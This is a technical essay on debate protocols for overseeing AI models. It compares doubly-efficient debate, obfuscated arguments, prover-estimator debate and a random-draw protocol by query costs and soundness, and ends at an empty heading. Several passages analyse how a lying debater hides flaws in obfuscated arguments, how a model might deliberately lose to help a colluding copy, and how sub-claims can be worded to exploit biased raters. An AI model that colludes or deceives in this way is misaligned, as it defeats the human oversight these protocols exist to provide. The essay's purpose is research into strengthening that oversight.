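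Checking one point is enough because a false answer changes a polynomial at almost every point, whereas it changes only one entry in an ordinary list. Two different straight lines cross at most once, and two different polynomials of degree m agree on at most m points. So if F gives even one false answer, it differs from P(G(z)) almost everywhere. For a computation of a million steps and an oracle of degree 1,000, the two agree on at most a billion points. In a field with 2^128 elements, the verifier picks one of these points with probability at most about 3 × 10^−30.

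The table compares the four protocols. N is the number of oracle questions in the computation, n is the length of the input, D is the circuit's depth, and k is the number of levels of questions. In the protocols without cryptography, a false claim succeeds with probability at most 2^−σ. Õ omits logarithmic factors and, for verifier time, also factors that depend on the length of a question and the strength of the cryptography.

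| Setting | Verifier's queries | Verifier time | Rounds | Holds against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust computation, questions fixed in advance | O(σ/ε) | Õ(σ(εND + 1/ε + n)) | Õ(D) | any prover |
| Robust computation, questions may depend on answers | Õ(σk/ε) | Õ(σk(εND + 1/ε + n)) | Õ(kD) | any prover |
| Robust computation, with cryptography | O(1/ε) | Õ(1/ε + n) | O(1) | polynomial-time provers |
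| Low-degree oracle, with cryptography | 1 | Õ(n) | O(log n) | polynomial-time provers |

Without cryptography, the verifier's time still grows with the number of questions if ε stays fixed. For a million questions and ε = 1%, the term εND is 10,000 times the depth of the circuit. Software does this work, so it requires no additional human answers.

*Incrementally Verifiable Oracle Aided Computation* (2026) studies another restriction, in which the oracle signs its answers. The signatures would prevent Alice from inventing answers, but if the oracle is human judgement, a person would have to give her a signed answer to every question, which is the work the proof was meant to save.

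### Does debate need equally able and truthful debaters?

Chen, Kalai and Xi want to avoid debate because they doubt its assumptions. They say it requires two models with the same computational abilities, proper incentives to debate, and at least one truthful side. They find the last requirement especially worrying, and trace it to the assumption of Irving and colleagues that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

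The definition of doubly-efficient debate doesn't require the debaters to have equal abilities, since the honest one has to win even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. Alice can be any amount stronger than Bob, as long as he can repeat her computation and predict the raters' answers. If he can't, making her equally weak won't help him find the flaw.

In practice, developers could use two copies of one model. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* also describes the system that looks for flaws as superhuman. Copies have equal abilities but probably share blind spots. If Alice wrongly predicts that raters would approve a clause, Bob may well make the same mistake and leave her prediction unchallenged.

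The definition also doesn't assume that either model is truthful by disposition. It requires only an honest winning strategy that a model has enough compute to carry out, and when a claim is false, a Bob who cares only about winning can use that strategy. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that such strategies exist for computations whose transcripts people could check, whereas the 2018 proposal had to assume they exist. The objection about truthfulness therefore applies better to the original proposal than to their protocols.

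The objection about incentives is harder to answer. If a claim is false, the guarantee holds only when Bob follows the honest strategy or another winning one. If he deliberately disputes a correct step in a false transcript, the verifier accepts Alice's claim. Training should discourage this, because Bob loses the game. But Bob may not learn the winning strategy, and a model that has learned to pursue another goal might lose on purpose to help a copy of itself.

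In a proof with one prover, Alice has nobody to collude with. Soundness holds against any strategy she might use or, in the cryptographic version, any strategy she could feasibly carry out. I think this is the main advantage of dropping Bob.

In exchange, the verifier needs hundreds of human answers instead of one when ε is 1%, and the method covers only computations that are already robust.

### Is human judgement robust or low-degree?

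*How to Avoid Debate* defends robustness by arguing that people make mistakes, so a conclusion that a few wrong answers could overturn means little. A robust computation does protect against these mistakes, even when most raters share them. If it tolerates 2% false answers and raters are wrong on 1% of the questions, Alice can falsify another 1% without changing the result.

Contracts are a counterexample, since a single misplaced comma can cost millions. Chen, Kalai and Xi suggest that redundancy could make many tasks robust, for instance by rephrasing a question or taking the majority answer of several people. Redundancy helps against random noise, but it doesn't make a contract robust in their sense. Suppose five raters judge each of 3,000 clauses and the majority decides. Changing three of the 15,000 answers then reverses the verdict on a clause. That is one answer in 5,000, a smaller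 fraction than the one in 3,000 needed with a single rater per clause. The spot checks would take more than 10,000 human answers, while one rater could judge every clause with 3,000.

Questions that cover several clauses at once don't save reading either. For the verdict to stay the same when a fraction ε of the answers are changed, each clause must appear in more than that fraction of the questions. Otherwise, changing every answer that involves a harmful clause could make it look harmless. The average question therefore covers more than εN clauses. The verifier checks 2/ε questions, so raters can expect to read more than 2N clauses in total, which is over twice the length of the contract. Whenever a single clause can decide the outcome, spot checks require more human reading than the whole document does.

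Robustness is more plausible for conclusions that combine many judgements, such as whether most studies in a review are sound. If 700 of 1,000 are sound, 199 answers can change without affecting the conclusion. If 501 are sound, one answer can reverse it. The formal definition requires robustness on every input, so even a majority vote fails it. The soundness proof needs robustness only on the input in question, but the verifier may not know in advance whether that input is a close case. (Fractional block sensitivity, the measure of fragility in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, is closely related.)

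Chen, Kalai and Xi haven't tested their protocols on real tasks. They leave open which oversight tasks are robust and whether redundancy can make other tasks robust. Their verifier also needs a description of the computation developers want, and they leave open what to do when developers can't provide one.

Low degree is a much less natural assumption for people. The protocol's only query is at G(u), a random element of the field, which will almost never correspond to a meaningful question, so a rater can't answer it. The proof of IP = PSPACE fails for human judgement for the same reason. The assumption suits databases better, because anyone can extend a table of zeros and ones to a low-degree polynomial. However, computing the polynomial's value at a random point generally means going through the whole table, so the verifier needs a trusted party to do that.

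A developer could also replace the raters with a reward model. Its code is available, so the computation no longer contains a black box, and the classical proofs with one prover apply. Alice could then prove that the reward model would approve every clause, but not that people would.

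## What if the honest debater cannot find the flaw?

In the one-query protocols a rater judges a single step, but Bob has to redo the whole computation to find that step. Alice's argument can be drawn as a tree. She splits her claim into q sub-claims, splits each of those into q more, and continues for d levels, until the claims are simple enough for a person to judge. The bottom of the tree then holds q^d claims, which is a trillion when q = 10 and d = 12. Even if the debate takes only a minute of the rater's time, Bob would need almost 32 years to prepare for it if he could check a thousand claims a second.

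A single path down this tree includes only 12 splits and 120 sub-claims. In recursive debate, the debaters write out just that path. Alice states ten sub-claims, Bob names one he thinks is false, Alice splits that one into ten, and so on until a rater judges the final claim. This works if Bob can tell which of the ten sub-claims is false without examining everything beneath it. A trained model can often do this, because it has learned to recognise answers that people would need a very long argument to establish. However, Alice chooses how to split the claim, and she can choose sub-claims that neither debater can judge without that full examination.

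### A flaw that neither side can locate

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported that honest debaters had been unable to find the flaw in some of their debates between people about physics questions. Even after the rules were changed to stop debaters from dodging questions or shifting the meaning of words, dishonest debaters could build arguments with a fatal error that was very hard to find. Both sides know that the conclusion of such an obfuscated argument is wrong, but neither knows which few of its many steps are false.

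A dishonest debater needs no special insight to build such an argument. They pick a sub-claim that is probably true if their answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong. The sub-claim has to sound like something an honest debater would say and, if assumed, support the answer. They then defend the sub-claim in the same way. After many repetitions, they are either defending something true or have collected several false assumptions that make the wrong answer easy to support.

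One example from cryptography is RSA-2048, a published number of 617 digits. A fast test shows that it is not prime, but nobody knows its factors. Suppose Alice claims that it is prime. She picks a number X and argues that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above X. Bob knows that at least one of these statements is false, but he can't say which without learning something about the factors. If Alice instead divides the candidates into ten ranges, and divides each disputed range into ten again, the debate takes about 300 rounds to reach a single number. If Bob guesses, he has roughly a one in ten chance in each round of staying in a range that contains a factor.

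Giving the debaters equal ability doesn't solve this problem. If Alice and Bob are copies of one model, neither can factor the number, but only Bob needs to. Alice can claim, without checking, that no range contains a factor, while Bob loses unless he names the range that does.

Bob could argue that the number fails the primality test and that a mathematical proof shows the test is reliable. Alice can reply that some step of this proof must be wrong, though she doesn't know which. The judge now has two long arguments, and each debater claims that the other's contains an error somewhere. Any step the judge checks in Bob's argument will be correct, and so will almost any step in Alice's.

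Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat debate, because Bob might persuade the judge that errors in a proof are much easier to find than factors. They found no such difference in their physics questions, which included the iceberg, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. Honest arguments there were also long and depended on many steps. They began to write out two of these arguments as trees, and each had about 30 claims before it was half finished. At the bottom of the trees, the debaters disagreed at most over whether a claim was almost certain or 96% likely. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater, and Barnes and Christiano thought this was probably unreasonable.

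They concluded that one can trust a large argument only if random checks would reveal an error in it. Either the argument must be small enough for such checks to find a single flaw, or its conclusion must stay correct unless the argument contains many flaws. Debaters limited to polynomial time would therefore let a judge verify only problems in MA, the class for which a polynomial-time verifier that can flip coins can check a written proof. With computationally unlimited debaters, a judge can verify problems in PSPACE, or in NEXP if the debate includes cross-examination.

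### Writing out everything, or testing Alice

Doubly-efficient debate avoids obfuscation by giving up recursion. Alice has to write out the full argument in steps that people can judge, and Bob has time to check all of it, so she cannot hide a flaw in a claim that nobody has expanded. For software, this would mean documenting how and why every piece of the code works, in enough detail to answer any reasonable criticism in advance. Requiring the full argument excludes the tree with a trillion claims, even if both models can give the correct answer and any one path through the tree would be short.

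As an alternative, *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* discusses letting Bob test whether Alice can answer the kind of question she relies on. In the factoring example, Bob multiplies two primes of his own and asks a fresh copy of Alice whether the product has a factor in a certain range. If the copy wrongly says no, Bob reveals the factor to prove it. Bob must therefore make solved problems that Alice can't distinguish from the real ones, and for some problems he can't. For example, if the task is to find an input that gives a cryptographic hash function a particular output, producing even one solved case is as hard as the original task. A commenter also pointed out that the copy could answer "I don't know". According to the reply, nobody had worked out how to formalise when two problems are similar enough for this answer to count against Alice.

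### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, take the search for the flaw away from Bob. Alice, the prover, splits the claim, and also chooses which sub-claim to pursue. Bob, the estimator, only says how likely each sub-claim is to be true. They published the protocol in June 2025 and revised the paper in July 2026 to correct an error in the main theorem. In the revised version, the debate runs as follows:

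1. Alice answers the question yes or no. Bob gives the probability that the right answer is yes, and a trusted random draw turns his probability into a yes or a no. Alice earns a small reward if the draw matches her answer.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right. She then splits the claim into q sub-claims.
3. Bob gives a probability for each sub-claim in turn, and a random draw settles each answer before he moves on to the next. His later probabilities may depend on the earlier draws.
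4. A rule agreed in advance combines the q answers into a yes (1) or a no (0) for the claim. If Alice called Bob's earlier probability p too low, she scores the result minus p. If she called it too high, she scores p minus the result. If she called it about right, she scores nothing.
5. Alice picks one sub-claim, and the debate returns to step 2 with that sub-claim as the new claim.
6. After d rounds, the claim is simple enough for a person. Alice again says in which direction Bob is wrong, the verifier makes one judgement query, and the answer replaces the combined result in the scoring. A copy of Alice that hasn't seen the debate supplies the details the rater needs, so she can't tailor them.

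Bob's score is always the negative of Alice's. The verifier adds up the scores from all the rounds instead of declaring a winner, and later rounds count for more.

Suppose Alice splits a false claim into ten sub-claims, exactly one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true and ensures that exactly one comes out false when their truth values are drawn. Alice picks a sub-claim and says that 90% is too low. She gains 0.1 if the sub-claim is true, which happens nine times in ten, and loses 0.9 if it is false, so on average she gains nothing. She does no better by saying that 90% is too high. Bob can therefore defend himself without finding the flaw, by expressing his uncertainty accurately.

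In code review, Bob might not know which line of a large program contains a bug, but he can say that such code usually has one. Alice then has to show that his doubts are excessive, for instance with reliable tests.

### The stability condition

Bob could misuse his ability to express doubt. If a true conclusion requires all ten sub-claims to be true, he can state a 90% probability for each and arrange the draws so that one is always false. Each probability is off by only ten percentage points, but the conclusion comes out false every time, so honest Alice needs arguments in which small errors have limited effects.

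Let D be the rule that combines the answers and z* the list of true answers. Let z be a random list in which each answer is wrong with probability at most ε, and the errors may coincide in any pattern. The argument is **ρ-stable** at a question if, for every ε and every such z,

P(D(z) ≠ D(z*)) ≤ ρε.

A smaller ρ means a sturdier argument. The table applies the definition to ten sub-claims, with 12 levels that all use the same rule.

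| Rule and true answers | ρ | ρ^12 |
|---|---|---|
| All ten must be true, and all are | 10 | a trillion |
| At least six must be true, and exactly six are | 6 | about 2.2 billion |
| At least six must be true, and all ten are | 2 | 4,096 |

In the last row, Bob has to make five answers false at once to reverse the conclusion. With 10ε expected errors, he can do this with probability at most 2ε. In the first row, ρ is as large as q, so the argument meets the condition but there is no saving. The definition in the 2025 version required ρ to be below 1, so errors had to shrink as they moved up the tree.

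That version also gave a way to make arguments stable, which is to support each claim with enough independent pieces of evidence that a majority vote tolerates errors in a few. The protocol can't check that the evidence is independent, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that safety depends on this when developers use the voting method. A forum post, *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate’s stability construction*, considers a case where each piece of evidence is wrong 1% of the time because all of them rely on the same faulty source. The majority is then also wrong 1% of the time, however many pieces Alice collects, and checking them one at a time reveals nothing unusual. Even a correlation of 0.01 between errors makes any amount of evidence worth no more than 100 independent pieces. According to the post, no specialist has checked the argument, but the limit of 100 follows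 from the standard formula for the variance of an average.

### Why honesty pays

In the revised proof, the initial reward is 1/ρ^(d+1), the first round has weight 1/ρ^d, and each later round has ρ times the weight of the one before, until the human answer has weight 1.

In the sturdiest argument in the table, where ρ = 2, Bob has an error of 0.8 if he gives a true claim a probability of only 20%. To fit this figure, his probability for at least one sub-claim must be off by at least 0.4. Alice knows the true answers, so she pursues the sub-claim on which he is furthest off. He can halve his error again in the next round, but its weight doubles. If he does this for all 12 rounds, he reaches the rater with an error of 0.8/4,096 at weight 1. If he instead gives accurate probabilities straight away, he has an error of 0.8 at weight 1/4,096. He loses the same amount either way, and it is more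 than he gained by reducing Alice's initial reward.

The main theorem has two parts. It assumes a distribution of questions, such as those used to train a model, and γ is a small fraction of them.

- **Completeness:** Suppose one version of Alice knows the right answer to the question and to every sub-claim in the tree, and the tree is ρ-stable, with each condition failing on at most a share γ of questions. Then an honest Alice can secure an expected score of at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on at least a share 1 − 2γ of questions, against any Bob, however much computing power he has.
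- **Soundness:** For every strategy of Alice's and every η > 0, some Bob of limited size keeps her average score below (the probability that her answer is right)/ρ^(d+1) + η.

Soundness doesn't require stability. If Alice uses a fragile or obfuscated argument for a false answer, Bob can still keep her score low. *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) therefore describes stability as a condition for usefulness, not safety. Without stability, an honest Alice may be unable to win with a true answer, but training still discourages lies.

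### What it costs

Each debate needs one judgement query, in the last round. But the rewards for honesty are small, so training needs many debates. If Bob picked sub-claims at random in ordinary recursive debate, he would reach a single flaw about once in q^d debates. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say their protocol needs O(ρ^d) debates for a useful training signal. With q = 10, d = 12 and ρ = 2, the number of debates, and so of human judgements, falls from a trillion to a few thousand.

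The debaters' work in one debate is bounded by O(q·2^(3q)·n·d³/η²) queries to Alice's model, where n is the length of the question. The bound is exponential in q because Bob has to represent the probability of every combination of q answers, and there are 1,024 combinations when q is 10. He also needs an η well below the reward for honesty. By the revised proof, η = 0.01/2^13 keeps Alice's error rate below 5%. With that η and n = 1,000, the bound is about 10^28 queries, ignoring constant factors, which is far more than the 10^12 claims in the whole tree.

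The protocol does have an advantage for large enough trees, because with q and ρ fixed the bound grows roughly like ρ^(2d), or 4^d here, while the tree grows like 10^d. With the other figures unchanged, the bound falls below the size of the tree only at about 58 levels, where neither amount of computation is feasible. The theorem shows that obfuscation need not give a liar an exponential advantage, but it doesn't provide a Bob that is feasible to run on the 12-level tree. A trained model might find good probabilities with far less computation than the proof's construction.

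### An average guarantee against a known opponent

Soundness limits Alice's score averaged over questions, so it guarantees little about any one verdict. Bob's probabilities may be badly wrong on a particular contract, as long as those errors don't give Alice an advantage overall. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe the payoff as imperfectly correlated with correctness. This may be enough for training, where each verdict is one of many, but not for a company deciding whether to sign a particular contract.

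Deterring rare lies also takes more work. If Alice lies about one contract in a thousand, the theorem lowers the limit on her score by only a thousandth of the reward for honesty, so η has to be smaller than that to ensure that lying lowers her score. The bound on Bob's work grows with 1/η², so deterring lies that are ten times rarer makes the bound a hundred times larger.

Bob's strategy also depends on Alice's. The theorem first fixes her strategy and then shows that Bob has one that does well enough against it, but he may need a different strategy if she changes hers. In doubly-efficient debate, by contrast, Bob follows one honest strategy that works against any opponent.

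Game theorists analyse this situation with a **Stackelberg equilibrium**, in which one player, the leader, commits to a strategy, and the other, the follower, sees it and picks the best response. The leader chooses the strategy that earns the most, given how the follower will respond. Alice is the leader here, and if she often lies, the follower can push her score below what honesty would have earned. So in any such equilibrium she answers almost all questions correctly.

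The proof constructs Bob by correcting him repeatedly. He starts by giving every combination of answers the same probability. Whenever Alice can tell his guesses from the truth, the proof adjusts his probabilities to remove that advantage, until she has none left. No one can run this procedure, because every correction requires the true answers, which may take exponential time to compute. It proves only that a reasonably small Bob exists. For training, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest updating Bob several times for each update to Alice, so that he has time to adapt to her. A 2026 protocol by Li and colleagues removes both weaknesses for the same class of problems.

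Guan and Hou describe *When Debate Fails* as the first complete test of the protocol with language models trained by reinforcement learning, on long-text tasks with checkable answers. They carefully matched the rewards to the theory but, according to their subtitle, still ran into misaligned incentives.

### Has the problem gone away?

Beth Barnes, who first described obfuscated arguments with Christiano, replied to the announcement by Brown-Cohen and Irving. She was impressed by the technical work but found the paper's title "a bit misleading". She thought the protocol doesn't solve the examples in the original post and shouldn't much change anyone's opinion of whether obfuscation is a problem for recursive methods. A judge can always avoid being fooled by rejecting every argument that might be obfuscated. The hard part is still accepting honest arguments that are long and depend on every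 step, and the stability condition excludes those.

Jacob Pfau, a co-author of the safety case sketch, questioned this. He expected that most people who knew about obfuscation would see the soundness result as significant news, unless they already thought that only completeness was at risk. Barnes answered that she had always seen obfuscation as a completeness problem. On that reading, they disagree mostly about which part of the problem was open, and the protocol leaves completeness open.

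Barnes saw two ways debate might still work. First, obfuscated arguments may be rare in practice, perhaps because honest debaters can usually find a compact argument with several independent lines of evidence. She suspected that the honest debaters in her own experiments could have done this more often. Second, a better protocol might recognise when the debaters understand a subject well enough to see which branch contains a flaw. They can do this for the proof of a primality test, but not for an argument about a number's factors. A compact, stable argument may not always exist, and she cited Christiano's example of translation learned without any parallel texts. A model might translate well because of patterns across a whole language, and there might be no short list of independent reasons for its translation of a particular sentence.

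Another commenter, Gurkenglas, asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. Irving replied that the theory gives both debaters the same heuristics, as if they were the same model or very similar ones. If Alice is much stronger, or Bob can't see her context or reasoning, she may be able to steer the debate in ways he can't answer. Requiring shared heuristics is stricter than the requirement in doubly-efficient debate, where Bob only has to be able to recheck what Alice has written.

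Charlie Steiner raised the case of raters with a consistent bias, such as judging every gloomy claim improbable. Alice writes the sub-claims, so she could word them to make the raters' answers contradict each other. She would then score against Bob if he predicted those answers, and also if he stayed consistent. Irving agreed that this is a big issue. He argued that debate is a faster way to evaluate a large tree of human judgements, and that biased raters can make the tree itself unsafe before any debate begins.

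Experiments could investigate whether most useful questions have stable arguments. Pfau proposed asking whether a particular textbook uses one theorem to prove another, with a judge who can't see the proof. A dishonest debater could offer a different but correct proof, so the honest one would have to argue about what makes a proof natural or standard. Pfau wasn't sure what would count as independent evidence for such a judgement.

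## How many judgements are unavoidable when flaws are hard to find?

Prover-estimator debate ensures that lying doesn't benefit a debater on average, but a company with one contract to sign needs a verdict on that contract. In October 2026, Li and colleagues published a protocol that works for the same class of arguments and gives a guarantee for each question. They also proved that if the only way to find a flaw is to ask the human judgement oracle, every protocol needs nearly as many queries as theirs.

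The running example is an AI agent that carries out a social science research project. Alice defends the finished paper and says one of its statistical assumptions is justified. People would believe this if most of the published studies on the subject were correct and supported it. Suppose there are 99 published studies on the subject. Alice splits her claim into 99 sub-claims, one for each study, and says 66 are true.

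If the assumption is unjustified, at most 49 of the sub-claims are true, so at least 17 of the 66 that Alice says are true are false. Bob doesn't need to know which ones, because a random pick from the 66 has at least a 17 in 66 chance (about 26%) of being false. If Alice says that only 50 are true, her conclusion may depend on a single false answer, which a random pick would find only 2% of the time.

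### Fractional block sensitivity

Fractional block sensitivity, written ρ, extends this calculation to any rule for combining answers. A set of sub-claims is a **sensitive block** if reversing exactly Alice's answers to those sub-claims reverses the conclusion. If she says 66 of 99 sub-claims are true and the majority decides, any 17 of the 66 form a sensitive block, but 16 are too few.

To calculate ρ, give each sensitive block B a weight w_B of zero or more. The weights of the blocks that contain any one sub-claim may add up to at most 1. Then ρ is the largest total weight that this limit allows:

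ρ = max Σ w_B, where Σ w_B over the blocks containing i is at most 1 for every sub-claim i.

The total is large when there are many sensitive blocks that overlap little, which gives a liar many places to hide an error.

This is a linear program, a problem of maximising or minimising a sum under limits that are also sums. Every linear program of this kind has a dual, a second program with the same optimal value. The dual here puts a weight t_i of zero or more on each sub-claim, and every sensitive block has to contain a total weight of at least 1:

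ρ = min Σ t_i, where Σ t_i over the sub-claims in B is at least 1 for every sensitive block B.

Bob uses the dual weights to decide which sub-claims to examine. If Alice has hidden enough errors to change the conclusion, the sub-claims containing them have a combined weight of at least 1.

To find ρ when Alice says that 66 of the 99 are true, give each of the 66 a dual weight of 1/17 and the other 33 a weight of zero. Every sensitive block contains at least 17 of the 66, so its weight is at least 1, and the weights add up to 66/17. For the original program, spread the weight equally over all possible sets of 17 from the 66. Each sub-claim is in a fraction 17/66 of these sets, so the total can reach 66/17 before any sub-claim exceeds its limit. The two totals agree, which proves that ρ is 66/17, or about 3.9. (Li and colleagues give 4, the value that a two-to-one majority approaches as the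 number of studies grows.)

If Alice says that exactly 50 are true, reversing any one of those 50 answers changes the result. Each answer is a sensitive block by itself and needs a dual weight of 1, so ρ is 50. If the conclusion requires all 99 to be true and she says they are, ρ is 99 for the same reason.

Complexity theorists introduced this measure to study how functions depend on their inputs. *Rational degree is polynomially related to degree* (2026) attributes it to Tal (2013) and to Gilmer, Saks and Srinivasan (2016). It is closely tied to the average number of positions a randomised checker has to read to test an untrusted proof of the function's value. *Low-Sensitivity Functions from Unambiguous Certificates* (2016) also describes the versions without fractions. In the 66-study example, at most three blocks of 17 fit without overlapping, while a checker who wants certainty has to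 confirm 50 of the 66 sub-claims. The gap between 50 and 3.9 shows how much less Bob has to check if he accepts some risk of missing a lie.

### The protocol

Alice, Bob and the verifier agree in advance on the rule for combining answers, the number of levels d and a limit on ρ. A debate then runs as follows:

1. Alice answers the question yes or no.
2. She splits her claim into q sub-claims and answers each one. If these answers don't combine to give the answer she is defending, she loses.
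3. Bob calculates the fractional block sensitivity of this step from her answers. If it exceeds the limit, she loses.
4. Otherwise, Bob draws one sub-claim at random, with probabilities proportional to the dual weights. Alice now has to defend her answer to that sub-claim, and the debate returns to step 2.
5. After d levels, the verifier makes one judgement query about the remaining claim. Alice wins if the person's answer matches hers.

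Bob can't win with a false objection in step 3, because anyone can repeat the calculation from the rule and Alice's answers. For a majority vote, the calculation is a single division. An arbitrary rule for 99 answers could have more sensitive blocks than any computer could list, so in practice the parties would have to choose rules with a similar shortcut.

Alice can pass the check by claiming a wider margin than she has, but the wider the margin she claims, the more false answers she must give, and those expose her too. Suppose 49 of the 99 sub-claims are true. If she says that 50 are, she needs only one false answer, but the step is far too sensitive and she loses. If she says that 66 are, she passes a limit of 4 with at least 17 false answers. If she says that all 99 are, ρ falls to 1.98, and 50 of her answers are false.

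### Why repeated debates expose a lie

Suppose Alice defends a false claim and passes both checks. Let B be the set of sub-claims she answered wrongly. Her answers lead to the false conclusion and the correct answers lead to the true one, so correcting the answers in B reverses the conclusion. B is therefore a sensitive block, and its dual weights sum to at least 1. The weights of all the sub-claims sum to at most ρ, so Bob draws a sub-claim from B with probability at least 1/ρ.

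If he does, Alice has to defend another false claim, and the same reasoning applies at the next level. After d levels, with probability at least 1/ρ^d, she has either already lost or has to defend a false answer before a human judge. This holds whatever her strategy or computing power.

An honest Alice with a true claim always wins if, at every step, she can break the claim into sub-claims, knows the right answer to each and can keep ρ within the limit. Her answers then combine correctly, and the person agrees with her on whichever sub-claim Bob draws.

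An honest Alice never loses, so a single loss justifies rejecting her claim. The verifier can therefore repeat the debate and accept only if she wins every run. After m runs, the verifier accepts a false claim with probability at most (1 − 1/ρ^d)^m. About ρ^d log n runs reduce this to 1/n^c for some constant c > 0, where n is the length of the question. Alice gains nothing by remembering earlier runs, because Bob makes new random draws each time.

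With three levels of 99 sub-claims, the full tree ends in 99³ = 970,299 claims for people to judge. If Alice says at every step that 66 of the 99 sub-claims are true, ρ³ is about 58.5, so each run catches a lie with probability at least about 1 in 59. Each run uses at most one human judgement, and 268 runs are enough to catch a lie with at least 99% probability, so people make at most 268 judgements instead of nearly a million.

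The number of runs grows quickly as the votes get closer:

| Rule and Alice's answers at every step | ρ | ρ³ | Runs for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority decides; she says 99 are true | 1.98 | 7.8 | 34 |
| Majority decides; she says 66 are true | 3.88 | 58.5 | 268 |
| Majority decides; she says 55 are true | 9.17 | 770 | about 3,500 |
| Majority decides; she says 50 are true | 50 | 125,000 | about 576,000 |
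| All 99 must be true; she says they are | 99 | 970,299 | about 4.5 million |

If all 99 must be true, random draws need more human judgements than judging every claim at the bottom once. The developer has to consider the number of human judgements when choosing the limit on ρ. A higher limit lets an honest Alice use more kinds of argument, but every verdict then takes more runs.

These figures exclude any work people may have to do to check the splits. A split is valid only if the correct answers to the sub-claims settle the claim, and Li and colleagues require that people can easily verify this. If a person has to approve each split, the 268 runs could add as many as 335 approvals, even if Alice reuses the same splits whenever she defends the same claim.

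### The matching lower bound

Suppose the claim about the statistical assumption is true, and the vote at every level is 66 to 33. For the claim to be false, 17 of its 66 true sub-claims would have to become false. Each of those becomes false if 17 of its own 66 true sub-claims do, and each of these becomes false if 17 of the 66 human answers supporting it change. So it takes 17³ = 4,913 changed answers, out of the 66³ = 287,496 whose change could help make the claim false.

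If the changes fall at random within this pattern, the answer to any particular question has a 1 in 58.5 chance of having changed. Alice can act as if nothing had changed, and a checker catches her only by asking about one of the changed answers. A checker who asks ten questions therefore catches her at most 17% of the time.

The general proof hides the errors by drawing a sensitive block with probability proportional to its weight from the definition of ρ. Each sub-claim then falls in the block with probability at most 1/ρ. Repeating this inside each affected sub-claim, level by level, reduces the probability to at most 1/ρ^d for each question at the bottom. So for any checker that makes m queries, some change to the human answers reverses the conclusion while changing the checker's probability of accepting by at most m/ρ^d.

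The checker needs at least (1 − 2ε)ρ^d queries to be right with probability at least 1 − ε in both cases. In the example, 99% reliability takes at least 58 queries, and the protocol uses 268, less than five times as many. Li and colleagues call the protocol instance-optimal because the bound applies to each particular argument, whereas many lower bounds apply only to the hardest case in a class.

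The bound assumes all the questions at the bottom of the tree are different. If a conclusion requires 99 sub-claims to be true and they all come down to the same question, one judgement settles them all. Real arguments probably fall in between. For example, many of the 99 studies might use the same survey, so one judgement about that survey would settle part of many sub-claims.

It also assumes that the oracle is a black box, so the answer to one question reveals nothing about the others. People are more predictable. A rater who accepts a standard method in one study will probably accept it in the next, and a model that has learned such patterns could concentrate on unusual cases. Li and colleagues conclude that better protocols will have to relax the black-box assumption. They doubt that anyone could adapt the methods behind IP = PSPACE to human judgement.

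The theorem also assumes a fixed tree. The number of queries needed to check a given argument can't fall much further, but the verifier needs fewer if Alice can use a sturdier argument for the same conclusion, meaning one with a smaller ρ.

### Why one human judgement can still be enough

This lower bound is compatible with the one-query protocols, in which a person judges at most one step however long the computation is, because Li and colleagues count queries differently. They treat Bob and the verifier as a single checker and count every query that either of them makes. In a one-query debate over the same tree, Bob predicts the human answer to each of the 970,299 questions, finds the one that Alice got wrong and brings it to the verifier. Counted this way, the debate uses far more than 58 queries, although a person answers only one of them.

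The bound therefore limits the search for the flaw, which the two protocols divide differently. Li and colleagues mention in a footnote that they could reduce the queries in their setting to one with the method of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, but this would take time proportional to q^d, which they consider infeasible in most cases.

The two methods can also be combined, although Li and colleagues don't discuss this. Bob could hold the 268 debates with separate copies of Alice and compare her final answer in each with his own prediction of what people would say. He would go to the verifier only if they differed. If Alice is honest, the person confirms her answer, so a false objection by Bob fails.

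| Method for the tree with 970,299 final claims | Most predictions Bob makes | Most human judgements needed |
|---|---|---|
| One-query debate over the whole tree | 970,299 | 1 |
| Repeated debates with random draws | 0 | 268 |
| Random draws, with Bob checking the results first | 268 | 1 |

Like the one-query protocols, the combined method relies on Bob to predict human judgement accurately. If a developer doubts that he can, people should answer all 268 questions.

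Without such predictions, Bob doesn't have to be an AI model. He only checks the sensitivity of each step and draws at random, without judging whether a study is sound. Ordinary software could do both, so the verifier could take over his part and question only Alice. This would also remove the risk that Bob might lose on purpose to help her. A second model is still useful if it can predict human answers or recognise a bad study, because it can then often find a flaw much faster than random draws would.

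### Comparison with prover-estimator debate

The ρ in prover-estimator debate is the same quantity. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an argument is ρ-stable at a given step exactly when its fractional block sensitivity, calculated from the true answers, is at most ρ. The two protocols therefore suit the same arguments but give different guarantees.

Prover-estimator debate limits Alice's score only on average. With random draws, every false claim, even a lie that Alice tells about one contract in a million, has at least a 1/ρ^d chance of being caught in each run. Brown-Cohen and colleagues wrote in the July 2026 revision of their paper that they believed an average-case analysis was necessary. Three months later, Li, Xun, Chen and Brown-Cohen, who all co-wrote that revision, had a protocol without this limitation.

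Bob also has far less work to do with random draws from a majority vote, because he only needs to know how many sub-claims Alice says are true. In prover-estimator debate, the bound on his work includes a factor of 2^(3q), which is about 10^89 for q = 99 sub-claims.

Li and colleagues also describe honesty as a **dominant strategy**, one that is best whatever the opponent does. This is not strictly accurate for Bob, because against a particular liar he would do better to go straight to a flaw he recognises than to draw at random. But his fixed procedure works against every Alice if he repeats it often enough, so he doesn't have to learn how she plays, whereas in prover-estimator debate his strategy has to adapt to hers.

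This might make training easier. Guan and Hou found that debaters trained with the prover-estimator rules settled into strategies that didn't reward the truth. Li and colleagues expect dominant strategies to be much more stable in training, but report no experiments. The reward for honesty in a single debate is also small. In the 66-study example, a lying Alice may win as many as 98% of runs, so honesty raises her winning rate by less than two percentage points.

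### The relation to robust computation

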